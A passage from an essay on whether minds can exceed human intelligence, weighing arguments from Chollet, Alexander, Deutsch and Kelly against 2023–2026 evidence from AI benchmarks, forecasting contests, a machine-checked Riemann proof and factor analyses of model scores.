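Ranking by learning efficiency instead of skill can reverse the order. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A professional who played five games a day for 20 years would play 36,500. The program would beat the professional every time, but it needed more than 130 times as much practice, and a system that learned to play as well from 36,500 games would be far more efficient. Skill is the better guide to which of them will win at Go, and efficiency is the better guide to which will cope with a new game.

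Chollet's measure gives no reason to expect a ceiling at the human level. A machine that could learn Go from 1,000 games would learn more efficiently than people, and efficiency is what he wants to measure. He tied the measure to tasks and basic knowledge that people share because he didn't think a fully universal scale was possible. It can therefore show that a machine learns human tasks more efficiently than people do, but not how intelligent the machine is at things no human does.

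### A bundle of correlations

In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander argued that the word "intelligence" needs no mysterious essence behind it, any more than "strength" does. He was replying to critics who sometimes accuse people who talk about superintelligence of believing in such an essence, like one of Plato's forms. When people say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, they mean that he would beat her at lifting, wrestling, gripping and so on. One word can cover all these abilities because they nearly always go together. "Strength" is still a useful word even though it may be impossible to say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, if one is better at boxing and the other at lifting weights.

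Alexander supports the comparison by noting that verbal and mathematical SAT scores correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands at 0.76. The chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. This is lower than one might expect of the best chess player in the world, but it would be very high for someone who was good only at chess.

The comparison is limited because abilities that correlate among people may not correlate in anything else. A crane can lift far more than Tyson but would be useless in a boxing ring. Calculators have been better than any person at arithmetic for decades without improving at anything else. We therefore can't predict from the correlations among human abilities alone how improving one of a machine's abilities would affect the others.

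Alexander recognizes this and proposes a cause that could also apply to machines. Brains and modern AI systems are both large networks that learn from experience, and a larger network with more data learns almost everything better. GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at both halves of the SAT, although nobody had programmed either system with the rules of grammar or algebra. If he is right, the abilities of such systems will tend to rise together, though not at the same rate, and calling one system "more intelligent" will be useful for the same reason as calling one person "stronger". Only the record of AI systems, not an argument about the concept of intelligence, can show whether this has happened.

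### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, accepts that machines could think but denies that any mind could be of a higher kind than ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can understand. He compares this with the change from Roman numerals, which are impractical for large numbers, to ten digits whose value depends on their position, which can express a number of any size. Deutsch thinks that human thought made the same kind of jump, and that no higher level is possible. An alien or a machine could think faster than we do or remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers of their own.

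If this is right, the scale from mouse to Einstein is misleading in a different way, because there is a real step between chimpanzees and people but none like it above us.

Deutsch relies on the fact that a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. But a chimpanzee's billions of neurons could presumably carry out any computation too, if suitably wired, and chimpanzees don't do physics. Suitable hardware is therefore not enough, and Deutsch also has to show that the way people think can reach every explanation. He argues that believing in facts beyond human explanation is like believing in the supernatural. But something can be beyond our understanding without being supernatural, as tides are beyond a dog's. His claim is a reasonable conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted.

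It also leaves room for enormous differences. Kelly, who doesn't believe in superhuman AI, points out that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, and that in real life time can be the difference between life and death. A single modern chip can do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need 32 million years to do what the chip does in one second. Paper can make up for a poor memory, but using it is slow. Someone reading a proof of 100 million lines for eight hours a day, at ten seconds a line, would need 95 years and would forget the beginning before reaching the end.

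Errors also pile up. If a careful person makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, the chance of completing an argument of 100,000 steps without any is about one in 22,000. A colleague who checked every step and caught 99% of the mistakes would raise that to about 90%, but would roughly double the labor. So people can gain reliability and memory by spending more time and wages, but a long enough problem would require more than everybody on Earth could provide.

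Deutsch can reply that none of this concerns understanding, because a good explanation is short. Good explanations often are short, but some important truths may not have one that a human could get through in a lifetime. Mathematicians proved in 1976 that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. People understand why the method works, but nobody has ever held the whole proof in mind. If Deutsch is right, a mind that thought a million times faster than ours and never lost track of an argument would differ from us only in degree, but it could still finish a century of research in under an hour.

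### What thinking cannot hurry

A mind might be far above the human level and still not change the world quickly. Kelly calls the belief that it would "thinkism". He argues that no amount of thought will cure aging, because biologists have to wait for cells to grow and experiments to end. He also argues that physicists 1,000 times as clever as today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

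Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with three spent on thinking and nine on trials and approval. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would only cut the total to about nine years. Better thinking could help more, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A mind that chose which drugs to test well enough for half of them to succeed would get five times as many drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as before. Kelly also underestimates what one can learn from old data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws, and in 1915 Einstein explained why without any new measurements.

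In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the machines can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones.

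History gives them some support. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but most factory owners took about 40 years to rearrange their factories around electric motors, long after the motors worked well. A hospital or court could be just as slow to use a mind that was better than its staff at everything.

Their argument is about the effects of intelligence, though, and doesn't show a limit on intelligence itself. An electric motor was stronger than a factory hand from the day it was installed. The delay also depended on people making the decisions, since a motor can't persuade an owner to redesign the building or start a rival factory of its own. A mind that was better than people at persuasion and business might do both, so slow institutions would delay its effects less reliably than they delayed those of electricity.

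## 2023 to 2026: what AI systems show

Until a few years ago, every mind with a broad range of abilities was made of neurons. AI models can now attempt almost any task that people set in words or pictures, so they provide the first evidence from outside biology on two questions: whether a mind can exceed the human level, and whether the abilities of a mind unlike ours correlate closely enough for one number to describe them.

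### Seventeen million lines

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann Hypothesis, a rule about a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody could prove it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organizations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it the next day.

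The human comparison here is everyone who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. This time a person took part. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. But the new factor was Claude, since mathematicians had been available for all 167 years.

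Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If the draft is correct, humans could prove the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's proof is better evidence of speed than of a higher kind of thinking. The speed is hard to dispute, because AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*).

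The proof also bears on David Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that any mind can. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take 16 years. Deutsch could fairly answer that mathematicians will extract a shorter explanation, which is roughly what happened with a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, after an OpenAI model proved it in October. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, said the October proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

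### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found a way to measure part of a scientist's judgment, which a computer can't check the way it checks a proof. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The person or model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI program always wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

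The score is the number of hours the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the number the model needed. A model that took 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour final result was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favored the humans, because at least two experts tried each task and only the best attempt counted, whereas each model's score was an average over its runs.

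Fast thinking alone doesn't explain this advantage, because the measured time included the experiments but not the thinking behind them. Fast thinking may still help a model choose better experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by 38%, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no gain.

The experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment. The researchers found no new ideas in the 540 model entries they classified, or in any of the human entries. The tasks also came with a clear score to aim at. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from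 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

*rTaste* (Kanke 2026), from the same month, reports less favorable results for the models. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. A separate program then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' top-ranked experiments turned out to be the most valuable more often than random picks would have, but they weren't clearly better than the experiments the models had written down first. The two studies are compatible, because a researcher in the first could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, while the models in the second had to choose before seeing any results. Models may be good at following up evidence but mediocre at guessing which experiment to start with.

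### A tie at forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody knows the answers when the contest begins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result was a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every program.

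Other comparisons from 2026 gave similar results. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared models with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. In September AI programs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament anyone can enter, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

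A tie could mean that intelligence has a ceiling at the human level, but there are other possible explanations. The programs gained nearly 20 points on the professionals in about a year and may soon overtake them. Forecasting itself may also have a limit. Nobody can predict a fair coin better than half the time, and if the professionals already extract most of what anyone could know in advance about an election or a court case, a far more intelligent mind would beat them only narrowly. Several more years of ties would support the idea that forecasting has such a limit.

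### What a machine's success says about brains

When a machine does a task better than the best people, the human level can't be a ceiling for that task. At least for mathematics and the design of some experiments, this rules out the explanation that evolution stopped where it did because nothing better was possible.

Claude's proof is very weak evidence of how much gene editing or anything else could improve the brain, because AI systems use resources that no brain has. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, for 70 years, would get through about 6 billion words. In 2024 Meta trained its model Llama 3 on roughly 11 trillion words, or about 1,800 such lifetimes of reading. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and runs on 20 watts, while a large data center uses as much power as millions of brains.

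### Miscounting coffee mugs

The same generation of models still makes elementary mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

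The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model was right every time, over repeated tries and close variants. Even someone who is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text.

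Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures describe the models' weak spots rather than their performance on easy questions in general.

The models can do well on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models how objects in a scene would be arranged after something moved. People got 87% of the questions right when comparing positions, such as which of two things was closer, and 71% when judging whether things were within a certain distance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 94% and 86%. The people and the models answered different selections of questions, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-6 Astra seems to have judged distances in a picture better than the people did.

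Business judgment was a clearer weakness, at least in the summer of 2026. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six models on 413 questions about executive decisions, in an evaluation that took experts more than 4,000 hours. The best models gave an acceptable answer to about half of the questions, while human experts did so for more than 90%. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec offered an evolutionary explanation for this kind of unevenness. Seeing and moving have been under selection for hundreds of millions of years, so they are highly refined and hard to copy, while abstract reasoning is recent, rather poor and easy for machines to overtake. If he was right, the record of AI supports the view that selection hardly ever worked on mathematical ability and left much room for improvement. But companies can also train a model on millions of mathematical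 problems because a computer can mark the answers, which it can't do for executive decisions. This would explain the models' strength in mathematics just as well, without reference to evolution.

### Giving a machine an IQ test

In April 2025 the website Tracking AI reported that OpenAI's model o3 had scored an IQ of 136 on an online test from Mensa Norway. The model scored about 20 points lower on a test that had never been online.

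Leaked questions could explain a gap like that. Models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, including discussions of well-known puzzles and their solutions. Suppose that a test has 35 questions, and that a model can solve 60% of them, or 21, without having seen the answers. If its training text included the answers to 12, and it gets those 12 right and solves 60% of the other 23, its expected score is 25.8. On a test with an SD of 5 points, the extra 4.8 points add about 14 IQ points. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so leaks needn't account for the whole gap. Testers who want to avoid leaks have to write new questions and keep them secret.

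Secrecy doesn't help with the norms. These depend on age, and no fact about a language model would tell a psychologist which age group to compare it with. Adult norms are the natural choice, but they produce absurd results wherever computers are naturally strong. By the earlier figures for repeating digits (a mean of 7 and an SD of 1.3), a cheap computer that can repeat a million has an IQ of

100 + 15 × (1,000,000 − 7) ÷ 1.3 ≈ 11.5 million

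on that subtest, and it can do nothing else.

The most serious problem is that a test score may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Psychologists use a few puzzles to estimate a person's general ability because they know how scores on those puzzles correlate with other abilities in people. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a forum post replying to Scott Alexander's comparison of intelligence with strength, explains why this inference can fail for machines.

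According to the post, nearly everyone who takes an IQ test can also see, remember, handle objects and pursue simple goals, so the test doesn't need to check for these abilities. A language model may lack some of them and still solve the puzzles. Scores weren't fully comparable even between two generations of Estonian schoolchildren, and there is no good evidence that they are comparable between people and language models.

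### A general factor in machines

Researchers can also set human norms aside and look at how the models' own scores correlate. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of questions for AI, as a subtest. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. In models, it usually accounts for more:

| | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
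| Ilić (2023) | 1,232 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 66% |
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 | 90% |
| Zhu (2026) | 96 | 79% |

The two oldest studies are mainly of historical interest, because the models in them were far weaker than today's. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.48. Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac repeated the work on 591 models and concluded that the scores were better evidence of achievement (what a model had learned) than of intelligence. In the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling.

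The best recent study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used July 2026 results for 96 versions of leading models on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the standard test found only one factor.

A large first component is less impressive in models than in people, because the models were released at different times and the later ones are better at nearly everything. Similarly, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size among children aged 4 to 18 without an adjustment for age. If release date accounts for half the variation in each of two benchmarks, the two will correlate at √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5 even if they have nothing else in common. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and the data are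 compatible with no drop at all.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, avoided part of the problem by comparing models from the same period. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks. Among four released from September 2024 onwards, when companies had begun to train models specially for reasoning, it accounted for 64%. The drop may be a sign that models are becoming more specialized, but four models are too few to show a trend. They can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component has to account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, and it will usually account for much more.

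The effect of release date is a nuisance to remove, but it also bears on how far intelligence can be raised. It shows that as engineers improved their models, most of the measured abilities rose together, much as Scott Alexander expected of large networks that learn from experience. This doesn't show that the abilities had to rise together, because companies know which benchmarks their customers look at and work on all of them. A school that coached its pupils in every subject would also see all its marks rise, whether or not the pupils had become more intelligent.

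The general factor also covers only the abilities that the benchmarks measured. Zhu left the one benchmark with pictures out of the main analysis because too few models had results for it. The factor therefore doesn't cover questions with pictures, on which the best models made most of their mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*. A single number is still useful for the abilities that were measured. The average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation on benchmarks that imitate paid work, and using three factors raised this only to 81%.

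### A scale without human norms

Companies replace benchmarks as soon as models get nearly everything right, so an old model and a new one have often never taken the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, gets round this with the formula from item response theory, using whole benchmarks in place of single questions. A model with capability *C* is expected to score

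1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores at once. As Zhu recounts, the researchers placed 179 models on one scale in this way, using 38 benchmarks.

An invented example with *α* = 1 shows how the links work. The difficulty of an old benchmark is set to 0. A model that scores 50% on it then has a capability of 0, and a second model that scores 88% has a capability of 2. The second model scores 27% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. If a third model scores 73% on the new benchmark, its capability is 4. The first and third models never took the same test, but the formula puts them 4 units apart and predicts that the first would score about 5% on the new benchmark.

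Like Elo ratings, this scale needs no norming sample and has no upper limit. It could include people too, if enough of them took the same benchmarks. But it assumes one number is enough to describe a model. A model that proves theorems but miscounts mugs gets a position somewhere in between, and the exact position depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the researchers included.

Equal steps on such a scale also needn't mean equal gains in any particular ability. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method. Up to December 2025, efficiency at choosing experiments doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and after that with every 4.6. A ten-point gain therefore went with a 1.6-fold improvement in the earlier period and a 4.5-fold one in the later. The index ranked the models sensibly in both periods, but predictions made from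 it in 2025 would have greatly underestimated how good the next models would be at research.

Extending the scale further will need harder tests, which people may not be able to write. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that people normally write the questions, know the answers in advance and decide what each question should measure. All of this becomes difficult once the test-taker knows more than the examiner. The problem is less severe in mathematics, where a proof checker can certify 17 million lines that nobody understands, and in forecasting, where events show which forecasts were right. But no program can mark a peace treaty or a theory of justice in this way.
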